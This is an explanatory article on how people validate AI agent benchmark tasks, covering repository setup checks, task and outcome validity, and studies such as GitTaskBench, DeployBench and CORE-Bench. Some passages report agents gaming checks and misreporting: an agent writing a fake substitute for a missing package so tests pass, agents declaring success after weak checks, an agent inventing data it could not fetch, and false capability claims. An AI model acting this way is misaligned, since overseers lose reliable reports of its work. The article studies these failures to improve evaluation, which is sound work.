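# Human validation of benchmark tasks for AI agents: checking that repositories run and that scores can be trusted

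## What a repository task contains and how it can be faulty

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. An agent consists of an AI model and the software that runs it, and it works in steps using tools such as a command line. In many of these benchmarks, each task comes with a code repository, the folder that holds a program's source code and documentation. The agent has to install the program, run it and produce a correct output. Before release, the builders often do human validation, which means having people attempt the tasks to check whether the software works and whether the tasks can be completed.

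AI companies use benchmark scores to decide which models to release and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* ties accurate measurement to the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. The same post estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. A model that fails because the tasks are broken looks weaker than it is, and a company that relies on the score may release it with too few safeguards.

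### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark task requires an agent to use an open-source library to extract every table from a PDF report and save the tables as a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet. This task is invented, but it resembles some real ones. *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 54 tasks built on public repositories. Four of them involve extracting content from PDFs, and one of the repositories is PDFPlumber, a Python library for reading PDFs.

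The repository contains the library's code and a README, a text file where the maintainers explain what the software does and how to install it. It also contains a list of dependencies, the other software the library needs to run. In Python projects, this list is often a file named requirements.txt.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness"), passes the model's commands to a command line, returns the output, and limits time and steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

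The work usually takes place in a container, an isolated environment where the builders set up the operating system, installed packages and files so that every attempt starts from the same state. Inside it, the agent reads the prompt, opens the README and runs the installation command. If an error shows that a package is missing, the agent installs it too. It then writes a short script that applies the library to the PDF, checks the resulting rows, corrects the script and saves the file.

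When the agent stops, the grader, here a script, opens the CSV file and compares its rows with the expected ones. The test scripts in GitTaskBench write two true-or-false values for each attempt. "Process" records whether the agent delivered a non-empty file in a readable format, and "Result" whether the content met the task's standard. In one sample record, from a task with a repository for removing scratches from photographs, Process is true and Result is false, with a comment that the output's average overlap with the correct answer was 0.117. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, evaluators commonly repeat each task several times and report the share of passes.

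### Four parts, and a fault in each

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, treat a task as four interlocking parts:

- the instruction, which is the text the agent receives
- the environment, meaning the machine or container with its packages, files and network access
- the reference solution, which the builders made or chosen and know to pass the grader
- the grader itself

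Harbor's *Overview* documents a common format for such tasks that uses the same division. Each task is a folder containing an instruction file and separate directories for the container definition, the solution and the tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists processor, memory and time limits as a fifth component, while Tu and colleagues count resource limits as part of the environment.

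Any of the four parts can be faulty. The table gives one invented fault for each part of the PDF task, and its last row shows a sound task with a weak agent.

| Faulty part | The fault | What the agent does | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It asks for "a CSV file" without a name, and the grader opens only tables.csv | Extracts every table correctly and saves output.csv | Fail |
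| Environment | The container lacks one dependency and has no network access | Cannot install the library and runs out of time | Fail |
| Reference solution | It misses the table on the last page, and the builders copied the expected rows from its output | Extracts every table, and so delivers more rows than the grader expects | Fail |
| Grader | It compares files character by character | Writes 1200.0 where the expected file has 1200 | Fail |
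| None | The task is sound | Misreads merged cells and shifts a column | Fail |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell which failure came from the weak agent and which came from the four broken tasks. A second value such as "Process" narrows down the cause a little, but the record is the same whether the agent gave up during installation or the container made installation impossible.

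In practice, faults are often mismatches between two parts of a task that each look reasonable alone. Tu and colleagues found several in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from the sciences. In one task, the instruction named the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 hertz. In another, the instruction required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, but the grader searched the list for ordinary drug names. An agent that followed the instruction exactly would fail. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. Tu and colleagues suspect that builders become attached to their own solution and stop noticing which of their choices they left out of the instruction.

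Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, and found that 28 needed repair, some for more than one reason. In 57% of the 28, the grader did not match the instruction. For example, one grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction did not mention this. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a package version or a web page, had changed after release, which a manual check on release day cannot catch. In 29%, there were problems with the environment, mostly tight limits on memory or time.

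Finding the cause of a failure requires reading the record of the attempt, and even the record does not always show the cause. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, includes an analysis of 746 failed attempts. In 141 of them, the scaffold or the environment crashed before the agent took a step. Another 79 left too little evidence to classify confidently. Together, these two groups make up nearly 30% of the failures, and neither could be counted against the agent.

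Patterns in agents' failures are an easier way to spot tasks that may be faulty. Anthropic's engineers consider a task most often broken when a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) likewise describes suspecting the task first whenever every agent failed it in the same way, and confirming a series of faults by correcting the specification and seeing the agents recover. It adds that agents sometimes all fail because they share a blind spot, so someone still has to inspect the task. The paper also shows how a reference solution can hide a fault. One was derived from the same function as the grader, so both contained the same physics error and their results agreed. The error was found only when three agents independently got the physics right.

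### Task validity and outcome validity

The usual vocabulary for these faults comes from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up. They split the inference from a score to an ability into two steps and state a condition for each:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
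- Outcome validity: the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

When both conditions hold, an agent that passes has the ability, and one that persistently fails lacks it. Each condition is an "if and only if" statement, so it can be wrong in two ways, one for each implication.

A task is not valid if it is impossible even for an agent with all the necessary skills, like the PDF task with the missing dependency. It is also not valid if a shortcut lets an agent pass without those skills. For example, if the builders left the expected CSV file in the container, an agent that knows nothing about PDFs could copy it.

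Outcome validity concerns only the grader. A false failure is a correct solution that the grader scores as wrong, like the file with 1200.0 in it. A false pass is a wrong or incomplete solution that the grader scores as correct, which would happen if the script checked only that tables.csv exists and has the right column headings. Zhu and colleagues use the broader terms "false negative" and "false positive", which also cover misleading scores from impossible tasks and shortcuts. The narrower terms are useful because the remedies differ. An impossible task needs a new environment or instruction, and changing the grader won't help.

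Both kinds of grading error occur in well-known benchmarks. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, one task was to find how long a route would take. An agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and passed, although the right answer was 63 minutes, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post that accompanies the checklist. In OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, the grader looked for page elements that live websites had since removed or renamed. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, where one leading agent's score was 28 percentage points too low.

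Some faults can be described as failures of either condition. τ-bench simulates customer service, and 38% of its airline tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these tasks as done if the database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, which resolved 35%. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, since the idle agent passes without using any ticketing rules, and later in the same paper as a violation of two items on the outcome list. The instruction fault in the table can also be described in two ways. Either the grader wrongly failed an agent that did the task as written, or the task required the agent to guess the right file name.

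*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents a checklist of 43 items in three parts, and a benchmark earns one point for each item it satisfies. Zhu and colleagues based the checklist on a survey of 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won awards at academic conferences. They also drew on faults documented in earlier studies, software testing practices and their own experience building benchmarks.

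Ten items concern task validity. They include stating exact tool versions, clearing away leftovers from earlier attempts, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, freezing the environment at release, verifying the expected answers and the setup, and looking into odd results from pilot runs. The outcome items depend on what the agent submits. For code, they cover the quality of the tests, and for text, they cover matters such as equivalent wordings and guessing. The third part covers reporting when builders know of a flaw they cannot remove.

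When Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting.

### Four questions behind the word "validated"

A builder who calls a task validated may have checked any of the following:

1. Does the repository run?
2. Can the task be done, from the given instruction, in the given environment?
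3. Does the grader judge rightly, passing correct outputs and failing wrong ones?
4. How hard is the task?

The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose the PDF library installs cleanly and its demonstration works, but the report in the task is a scan, and the library can read only text that a PDF stores as text. The repository runs, but the task can't be done with it. A task can also be possible when the library doesn't run, because a person could type the tables into a spreadsheet by hand. A human success is therefore evidence about the repository only if the person had to use it. Ni and colleagues checked both at once by having experts follow each repository's own instructions until they had outputs that met the requirements.

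A human check of a task covers the grader only if the person's output is run through the grader, not just inspected by the person, and a write-up can easily omit which was done. Even a run through the grader tests very little of it. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks automatically, includes a minimal version of this test, in which an untouched container must score 0 and the reference solution must score 1. A grader can meet both requirements and still reject every correct answer that differs in format from the reference, or accept a half-finished one. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay drawn from work on Terminal-Bench, proposes a more demanding standard for the instruction the grader is based on. If two experts each wrote a grader from the instruction alone, any output that passed one should pass the other.

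Difficulty is the last question because a faulty task can look like a difficult one. Bercovich describes task writers who start from a prompt that works and delete words until the models fail. The resulting task only looks hard, and repairing it may turn it from very hard to very easy. Most agents would fail the PDF task without a file name, for example, but adding two words would remove the difficulty. A low pass rate among agents is therefore weak evidence of difficulty until someone has answered the other three questions. One person's success does not measure difficulty either, unless the builders also record who the person was, how long the work took and how many others tried.

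## What it means for a repository to run

People use the word "runs" for very different achievements. For one person, a repository runs once the installation command has finished. For another, it runs only once the program has produced a correct result. Between the two lies a series of checks, each usually harder to pass than the one before:

1. A dependency file exists and lists the packages the software needs.
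2. Installation ends without error. In practice, the install command returns exit code 0, the number that marks a normal finish.
3. Imports succeed, meaning that the programming language can load the packages the code names.
4. The repository's own tests pass.
5. A named program produces output, such as a script from the README that writes a file.
6. The output is right.

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter series of levels, based on the build, test and run commands of 983 repositories. A repository can be installable, testable or runnable, and only a runnable one counts as fully set up.

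A benchmark task needs the fifth and sixth checks, run on the program and input that the task uses. Builders often stop earlier, because a script can easily apply the early checks to hundreds of repositories. *EnvAgent* (2026), for example, introduces a benchmark of 54 repositories in which most checks do not require running the full application.

### Passing one check and failing the next

ERPNext, a business application built on the Frappe framework, has a dependency file, but installing the application can still fail. In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave it to AI agents that set up repositories. ERPNext requires Python 3.14, but the container came with Python 3.11. One agent ran the install command anyway, and the command failed with a syntax error because the source code uses notation that Python 3.11 cannot parse.

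An installation can finish without errors and still leave out packages that the code imports. Tablib, a Python library for tables, lists the packages for some file formats as optional extras. In *EnvBench*, a benchmark of environment setup (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote an install script for Tablib that ran without errors but skipped the extras, so any code that imports them would fail.

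Zhou and colleagues' own agent got further with ERPNext. It installed Python 3.13 and an older release of Frappe, and Python could then import both packages. But when the agent listed the tests, it got 171 errors because the test files need a configured site. The database the application needs also never started.

Tests can pass even when the program does not work, because they often replace external parts, such as a database, with simple stand-ins. Li and colleagues' agent soon got the standard tests of commons-csv, a Java library, to pass, but the project's performance benchmark failed three times before it worked. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested an extreme case by building four small repositories that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. When the SetupX agent had no rule against faking the package, the tests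 passed in all 16 runs, usually because the agent had written a substitute under the missing package's name.

A program can also write a readable file with the wrong content, as happened in GitTaskBench's photograph task.

### How far the checks diverge

Several studies applied a weaker and a stronger check to the same environments. For example, *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents set up 44 AI research repositories on a machine with two GPUs, the processors that most AI code needs. The table gives the results of one agent or tool from each study.

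| Study | Weaker check | Passed | Stronger check | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliseeva and colleagues | The install script ends without error | 310 of 329 | A static check finds no missing imports | 22 of 329 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Static import check | 90 of 100 | Check inside the container | 38 of 100 |
| Li and colleagues | A test command succeeds | 110 of 122 | The main program or an integration test succeeds | 55 of 122 |
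| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | The AI framework can reach the GPU | 41 of 44 | The environment can compute on one GPU | 18 of 43 |

These rates depend on the agents, so they do not measure how many of the repositories a skilled person could get running. The drop from one check to the next is more informative.

The SetupX figures need careful interpretation. The static check looks for imports that match no installed package, without running the code. For the stronger check, Zhou and colleagues used two AI agents running on the same model. The "Prosecutor" works inside the finished container. It imports the core packages, tries some commands from the README, runs the tests and lists possible faults. The "Judge" then tests each possible fault with one or two commands, and the repository fails if any fault is confirmed.

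Zhou and colleagues describe the 38% as the share that passed the Prosecutor's test of whether the dependencies could be imported. However, 38% is also the tool's pass rate under the whole procedure, so failed commands and tests may account for part of the gap. The 90% is hard to reconcile with EnvBench's own results, where under 7% of the Python repositories had no missing imports. A newer model may explain some of this difference. The 90% may also include setups that merely ended without a crash, since Zhou and colleagues say that is all such tools' own success signals show. The stronger check is also fallible, because Matter found that SetupX mostly accepted the environments with faked packages.

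Li and colleagues found smaller drops on two other sets of repositories, from 34 to 25 and from 41 to 33. Their rule is lenient because one successful command is enough to reach a level, and a command that only prints the version number counts as a test. Some of the drop may come from libraries that have no main program to run.

A report that the tests pass can mean less than it seems to. Repo2Run, a widely used setup agent, treats an environment as ready once the test tool can list the tests, even if none have been run. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, an agent set up the Python client for the TerminusDB database, listed 1,499 tests and stopped. Another agent started the database server and ran the integration tests, and 122 passed.

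A repository can fail an early check in the series and pass a later one. Two of EnvBench's creators, both professional Python developers, wrote install scripts by hand for 30 repositories. All 30 scripts finished without errors, but only 20 of the repositories passed the static check. Some of these failures were real, such as modern code that still referred to a Python 2 module. Others occurred because the code chose its imports while running, which a static check cannot follow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared agents. The agent that left the fewest missing imports also had the lowest share of environments that could access the GPU.

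A test can fail even when the environment is set up correctly. Zhou and colleagues define a valid environment as a reproducible container in which none of the repository's tests or documented commands fails because of the setup. Failures caused by bugs in the project's own code do not count. A validator therefore has to find out why a test failed before blaming the environment.

### How often published code runs

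Many benchmark tasks use code that researchers released with a paper, and much of that code fails. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gathered 19 studies that tested whether published results could be reproduced from the available code and data. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce 1,480 of 2,000 studies (74%) across several fields. Pérignon and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce 484 of 1,008 (48%) in finance, nor could Collberg and Proebsting (2016) reproduce 311 of 601 (52%) in computer systems.

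These studies did not all apply the same check. The 74% comes from R code in Harvard Dataverse, a research archive. Matter gives the result as 25% of files running the first time, so the 74% includes code that a person could have repaired.

In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) sampled 100 replication packages (the code and data behind a paper) from ten years of a leading software engineering conference. Two developers, each with more than 12 years of experience, spent about 650 hours trying to run them, making repairs where needed. They got 40 packages to run fully and another 24 partly. Of the 40, only 13 ran without changes and 14 reproduced the paper's results.

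The second developer repeated the first developer's 37 failed attempts and changed the outcome of only one, by finding a missing parameter. This suggests that the packages caused most of the failures, although two people with similar backgrounds may also get stuck in the same places. The sample was also favourable, since only 796 of the conference's 1,372 papers had a package that was still online and contained something to run.

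Results from other fields vary with how the researchers chose the code. *Works on My QPU* (2026) found that about 35.5% of a small sample of quantum computing papers with code were executable. *ReproBridge* (2026) covers 36 papers from a machine learning conference. Reruns gave numerically compatible results for 1,029 of the papers' 1,463 reported measurements (70.3%). The other 434 include cases where the numbers were wrong, the code did not run or it needed too much computing power. The sample already excluded 14 papers whose code was unavailable, too expensive to run or dependent on closed models.

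### Why installation fails

A common cause of failure is a dependency file that names packages without their versions. The installer then fetches a recent release, where functions the code calls may have changed or disappeared. Muttakin and colleagues had to guess in such cases, and chose versions from about two years before the paper came out. The same problem affects the programming language and the operating system. One package from 2015 needed Ubuntu 12.04, which they could recreate only in a container. Installation can fail even when exact versions are given, as in a home-automation project that Zhou and colleagues describe, where the pinned versions conflicted with each other and the prescribed install command failed.

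Other failures come from missing binaries, the parts of a package that a compiler has to build for a particular system. Sapiens, a computer vision repository from Meta, depends on a package called mmcv. In ResearchEnvBench, `import mmcv` succeeded, but training failed at once because mmcv's compiled operators were missing. These operators have to match the installed versions of PyTorch, the AI framework, and CUDA, Nvidia's software for running code on GPUs, and repositories rarely document this step. Two agents spent 10 to 12 minutes each on Sapiens and built environments of more than 11 gigabytes, but both failed because the same file was missing.

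Hardware and drivers can also be incompatible with the software. A copy of PyTorch built for the wrong CUDA version may detect the GPU but fail when it tries to place data there. This helps explain why, across the four agents in ResearchEnvBench, 79.5% to 93.2% of environments could reach the GPU but only 41.9% to 48.8% could compute on it. Siegel and colleagues list two other causes of incompatibility: differences between processor types, such as ARM and x86, and old libraries that do not support new hardware.

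Links also stop working over time. Muttakin and colleagues could open 200 of the 213 package links in papers from 2024, but only 17 of the 47 in papers from 2015. Datasets and model weights also disappear, and a repository can install without errors even when they are missing.

The instructions may be wrong or incomplete. Matter cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code and text, did not document their external dependencies. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted README errors into types, including wrong versions, wrong file paths, mistyped commands and steps in the wrong order, then planted such errors in working READMEs to test agents. One altered README gave the minimum Python version as 3.6, but the project needed 3.8.

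People seem to complete more attempts when a repository is better prepared. In *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of computational social science, participants completed 72.2% of their attempts with uncurated repositories, 84.2% when the documentation was curated, and 90.0% when they also had a preset environment. The uncurated repositories took the least time on average, often because people gave up on them early, so a short validation time doesn't mean a repository is easy to run.

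### DeployBench: running the paper's experiment

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed *DeployBench* to avoid weak checks. Each of its 51 tasks gives an agent a research paper, the paper's code and a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) with little more than Linux on it. The agent has to set up the machine so that an experiment from the paper runs. The papers date from 2008 to 2025, and 25 tasks come from AI, 19 from computer systems and 7 from scientific computing. Of these tasks, 22 need GPUs, and five require the agent to build and start a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Agents may not use Docker, the usual container software, so they cannot use a ready-made environment.

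To validate each task, the builders inspected its repository, tried to run it, and dropped the task if the repository was broken or its data or model weights were unavailable. They then made a working reference deployment on a clean machine and chose a short experiment from the paper, such as one pass of training over the data, that still used the main parts of the software. They also wrote a setup script and a verifier for each task. The script rebuilt the environment from scratch and passed the verifier on all 51 tasks.

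The agent never sees the verifier, which reruns the chosen experiment and has two layers:

- The first layer is the same for every task. It searches the logs for common errors, such as missing packages, failed compilation and crashes.
- The second layer is specific to the task. It looks for the expected outputs or for other evidence that the experiment ran.

The task on AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models by training relatively few parameters, shows why the second layer matters. The verifier runs the repository's own training script on 64 examples for three steps. To pass, the run must use the GPU, finish without crashing and create new output files, including one that only AdaLoRA's central component writes. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex installed the repository's library, tested it on a toy model of its own, recorded "SUCCESS" and stopped. The paper's experiment then failed because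 the huggingface_hub package, which the toy model didn't need, was missing.

Five models from the first half of 2026 passed between 7.8% (GPT-5.4-Mini) and 51.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) of the tasks. Of their 255 attempts, 173 passed the general error search, but only 74 also passed the task-specific checks. A benchmark that looked only for common errors would have accepted 99 environments in which the experiment did not work.

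In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own rather than running out of time or steps. It had recorded success in 60 of these cases and partial success in 32. Some of the partial reports were accurate. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, could not adapt SILT, a data storage system from 2011, to a modern programming library, and said so. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same task by writing a 52-line compatibility file and changing eight other files.

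In 86 of the 102 cases where agents stopped, they had first run a meaningful check, such as a training command or one of the repository's programs, but it was the wrong check or too weak. In the other 16, they had relied on something trivial, such as an import or a help message.

The problem may come partly from the instruction. In the system prompt, the agent is told to set up the software and run "a simple test", and Wang, Qian and colleagues expect it to work out a suitable check from the paper and the code. An agent that tests the library on a toy model has arguably followed that instruction. Still, a researcher who wants to use AdaLoRA needs the real training script to work, so the verifier's standard is reasonable.

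### Where validators can stop too early

People who validate benchmark tasks can make the same mistake as the agents. A validator who stops at the README's demonstration would not notice that the PDF library cannot read a scanned report. Reviewers of research code face a similar problem. Muttakin and colleagues describe a 2023 package that earned official "available" and "reusable" badges before a user ran into critical errors in it.

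The safest approach is to write down, before starting, the exact command, the input and the output that will count as success, and then to run that command on a clean machine. A developer's own computer is a poor substitute because it may already contain packages, drivers or downloaded files that aren't mentioned anywhere in the repository.

Validators also need to record every change they make. Some repair is normal, since only 13 of the 40 working packages in Muttakin and colleagues' study ran unmodified. But a person who comments out a failing import, or replaces a missing package with a stand-in to make the tests pass, has validated a different repository from the one the agent will receive.

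The validation form should make it easy to leave a check blank. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to report which capabilities their environments had, then compared the answers with hidden tests. Codex made 4 false claims, against 16 to 20 for the other agents, largely because it left uncertain fields empty. Its environments were no better overall, but readers of its reports could see more clearly what still needed checking.

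## How people check a repository by following its instructions

The most direct way to validate a repository task is for a person to follow the repository's instructions from the first install command to the final output and note where they get stuck. GitTaskBench, which draws its tasks from 18 repositories, is a useful main example because Ni and colleagues describe both how they picked the repositories and how people checked them.

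### How GitTaskBench chose its repositories

Ni and colleagues began with everyday needs, such as colouring an old photograph or transcribing speech, and then looked for software that could meet them. They chose the subject areas using literature reviews, AI-assisted research, advice from specialists and their own experience. For each area, they had an AI research tool search GitHub for candidates. A repository had to:

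- be written in Python
- have at least 50 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and some activity in the past five years
- offer ready-to-use model weights and a simple setup

The team then looked at figures such as the number of copies other users had made, read the licence and change history, and tried the software by hand.

The one search prompt in the paper's appendix has somewhat different rules. It is for finding software that can colour old photographs, with PyTorch as a required framework and priority given to repositories that need no pretrained weights. It covers only one subject area, and the rules may have differed in others, so readers can't tell which version applied to borderline cases.

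The team chose tasks and repositories together. When a repository looked promising, they wrote more tasks around its main features, and 16 of the 18 repositories ended up with exactly three. This saves work because one installation serves several tasks. But the tasks tend to cover what the software already does well, whereas a real user starts with a need that the software may only partly meet.

### The completeness verification

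After selecting repositories, Ni and colleagues carried out what they call "completeness verification". Experts followed each repository's documented instructions and performed the tasks "exactly as an agent would". They looked for the dependency list and main configuration files, and made sure that the datasets and pretrained models were publicly available and in the right format. If a file was gated or an instruction was available only through an external link, the team added it to the repository.

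The stated aim was a human success rate of 100%, with outputs that met every requirement of the task. This rate was a requirement for including a task rather than a measurement, because the team would have to repair or leave out any task that nobody could complete.

Ni and colleagues do not describe the experts' machines or time limits, so it is unclear how literally to take "exactly as an agent would". The agents used Python 3.12 on machines with 33 gigabytes of memory and no GPU listed, and one of the scaffolds, SWE-agent, limited each command to 150 seconds.

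Such details can determine whether a task is possible. In one failed attempt in the paper's appendix, an agent could not load OpenCV, an image library, because it conflicted with the numerical library NumPy under Python 3.12. Ni and colleagues call the conflict unresolvable, but an expert with an older version of Python might never have run into it. In another attempt, the scaffold twice cancelled the installation of PyTorch after 30 seconds, where a person would have let it finish. In a third, the agent could not connect to the website it was supposed to read, so it made up the data.

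About 65% of the agents' failures came from setting up the environment. Some of these were surely the agents' own mistakes, but readers cannot tell how many without knowing where the experts started.

### A worked checklist: VideoPose3D

GitTaskBench has one task for VideoPose3D, a repository that estimates the three-dimensional positions of a person's joints from video. People took about three hours to get it working, longer than for any other repository in the benchmark.

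A checker has to run what the task requires rather than the README's main example. In the README for *3D human pose estimation in video with temporal convolutions and semi-supervised training*, the test commands run the published model on two research datasets, Human3.6M and HumanEva. The README describes support for a user's own videos only as an "experimental feature" and refers to INFERENCE.md for details. A checker could run both test commands successfully and still not know whether the software can process a new video.

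In a sample record in the GitTaskBench paper, the grader for this task rejected an attempt because the output had the shape (100, 1, 17, 2) instead of (frames, joints, 3). The last number is how many coordinates each joint has, so the agent had apparently delivered two-dimensional positions.

The table's second column gives what Ni and colleagues document for all their repositories. The third and fourth columns illustrate how a careful checker could apply each step to VideoPose3D, assuming the task supplies a short video clip.

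| Step | Documented by Ni and colleagues | Pass for VideoPose3D (illustration) | Repair allowed (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Experts check for essential dependencies, in files such as requirements.txt | In a fresh container, the program starts and finds PyTorch and the video tools it needs | Write down the versions that worked and give the agent the same list |
| Configuration | Experts confirm that key configuration files are available | The network settings in the command match the downloaded weights | Add a missing setting to the README |
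| Data and weights | Experts make sure that datasets and models are public and properly formatted; the team adds gated files | The weights download without an account and load without an error | Store a copy of the same file if the link is unreliable |
| Instructions | The team copies essential text from external links into the README | A reader who starts at the README can find every command for a new video | Correct a wrong path or command, and mark the correction |
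| Execution | Experts follow the instructions and perform the task | The documented commands turn the clip into an output file | Change documented options, but not the source code |
| Output | The output satisfies all task requirements | The grader accepts an array of the shape (frames, joints, 3) | None to the output; if the instruction omits the shape, correct the instruction and start again |

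The first row is easy to pass by luck. VideoPose3D's README requires PyTorch 0.4.0 or later with no upper limit, so the version on the checker's machine and the one an agent installs could have been released years apart.

Ni and colleagues document only two kinds of repair, adding gated files and copying in external instructions. Any other repair an expert makes must also be available to the agent, even one as small as installing a video tool by hand.

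Adjusting the software's options is a less clear case. People making the reference outputs for GitTaskBench could change a repository's parameters repeatedly to get the best possible result. That is sensible for making a reference, but in a walk-through it shows what the software can do after tuning, which may be better than what the instructions alone produce. If the checker keeps both the first acceptable output and the best one, readers can see the difference.

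### CORE-Bench: starting from code that already runs

In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published papers and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy or the label on a figure's axis. Siegel and colleagues wanted about a hundred papers from several fields, but checking whether one paper's code works can take a few hours, so they needed tasks that were realistically hard to solve but much easier to build.

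Their solution was to use CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their code as "capsules". A capsule contains the code, the data and a Dockerfile, which gives the instructions for building a container in which the code runs. Other people can usually rerun a capsule with little effort, so checking one takes far less work than checking an ordinary repository.

Siegel and colleagues downloaded information on all 5,090 capsules on the site and applied ten criteria. The criteria for field and programming language alone left 1,657 capsules, with 1,259 from computer science, 270 from the social sciences and 128 from medicine. The final benchmark has 90 capsules, with 37 from computer science, 28 from the social sciences and 25 from medicine. The team also tried to keep the fields similar in size, so readers cannot tell from the final count how many of the 5,090 would have met every criterion.

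The criteria made the benchmark practical to build, but each one also narrowed what it represents. The second column below lists these consequences.

| Criterion | What falls outside the benchmark |
|---|---|
| The capsule belongs to a publicly accessible paper | Unpublished code and code inside companies |
| The field is computer science, medicine or social science | Physics, chemistry and other fields |
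| The code is in Python or R | Code in other languages, such as MATLAB or C++ |
| The capsule has a README | Code without written instructions |
| The code runs in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware | Long simulations and large training runs |
| A fairly simple command reproduces the results | Procedures with many stages or manual steps |
| The output labels its results by figure, table or file name | Disorganised output that a person has to interpret |
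| Results vary little from run to run | Methods with a large random element |
| The capsule is smaller than 10 gigabytes | Work with large datasets or models |
| The results can be reproduced on a local machine | Code that fails, or that works only on CodeOcean |

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that many real papers would not meet these criteria, but argue that the criteria make the tasks clear and a high score attainable. For the README rule, they argue instead that most papers' code comes with a README, even though some capsules lack one.

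The last criterion matters most for interpreting a score. All the code in CORE-Bench works, unlike much of the code that researchers publish. Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include broken code because they were measuring whether an agent can rerun code, not whether a paper's claims are correct. That is reasonable for that purpose, but they also suggest that journal editors and conference organisers could use such agents to assess submissions. An agent doing that would have to recognise when code cannot be reproduced, and CORE-Bench has no cases that test this.

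### Three manual runs of each capsule

The team reproduced every capsule by hand three times. The runs supplied the expected answers, and also a range of acceptable values for the 17 of 181 questions whose answers vary from run to run. For these, the grader accepts anything inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time. If the results follow a normal distribution, the usual formula for n runs is:

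mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the runs, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of runs shrinks. With three runs, t is about 4.30, so the interval extends almost five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

This is why the criterion on variance was necessary. Siegel and colleagues rejected one capsule that calculates the probability of a spike. It gave 0.42 on their first run and 0.78 on the second. If a third run had given 0.60, the interval would have stretched from about −0.29 to 1.49, and the grader would have accepted any probability.

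The manual runs show that the code works and gives stable results when a person has everything in the capsule. But in the hardest version of the tasks, the agent gets the README without the Dockerfile and has to work out the dependencies and the right command alone. Siegel and colleagues do not report anyone attempting that version by hand. A task whose README leaves out an essential package could therefore pass all three runs, because the Dockerfile would install the package anyway. The experts in GitTaskBench worked from the documentation, which is closer to what its agents had to do.

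### What an author, a newcomer and a script can each miss

A task's author can check it with the least effort and knows what a correct output looks like. But authors fill in missing steps from memory, and their computers already contain the files they need. *AutoDataBench* (2026) describes the problems a team had when it tried to rebuild tasks from three existing benchmarks on its own machine. Some base containers existed only for x86-64 processors, and one package had no ready-made version for the team's ARM processor. Another task presumably worked on its author's computer, which had the test data, but nobody had ever uploaded that data to the repository.

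A person new to the task has only the repository and the instruction, so they are more likely to notice gaps in either. But they may fill some gaps out of habit. For example, someone who has often installed PyTorch may choose a compatible version without noticing that the README does not name one. A newcomer who solves the task honestly will also tend to miss shortcuts, such as an answer file left in the container. If the newcomer fails, someone still has to find out whether the repository or the person was at fault. Having a second person retry the failures can help, as Muttakin and colleagues did with their replication packages.

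Five people with computer science PhDs wrote and validated most of GitTaskBench, but Ni and colleagues do not say whether these five checked their own tasks or each other's.

A script can replay the reference solution on a clean machine, and builders can run it again whenever something changes. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of how to train agents on long tasks, shows that this can expose faults that human reviewers missed. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that people had screened. With internet access blocked for agents and reference solutions alike, the team had to exclude 17 tasks:

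- In nine, the grader's own tests needed the internet, so even the reference solution timed out.
- In three, the test names on record did not match those in the log.
- In two, the test tool could no longer load the tests in the stored container.
- In one, the tests passed before anyone had changed the code.
- The remaining two had other defects.

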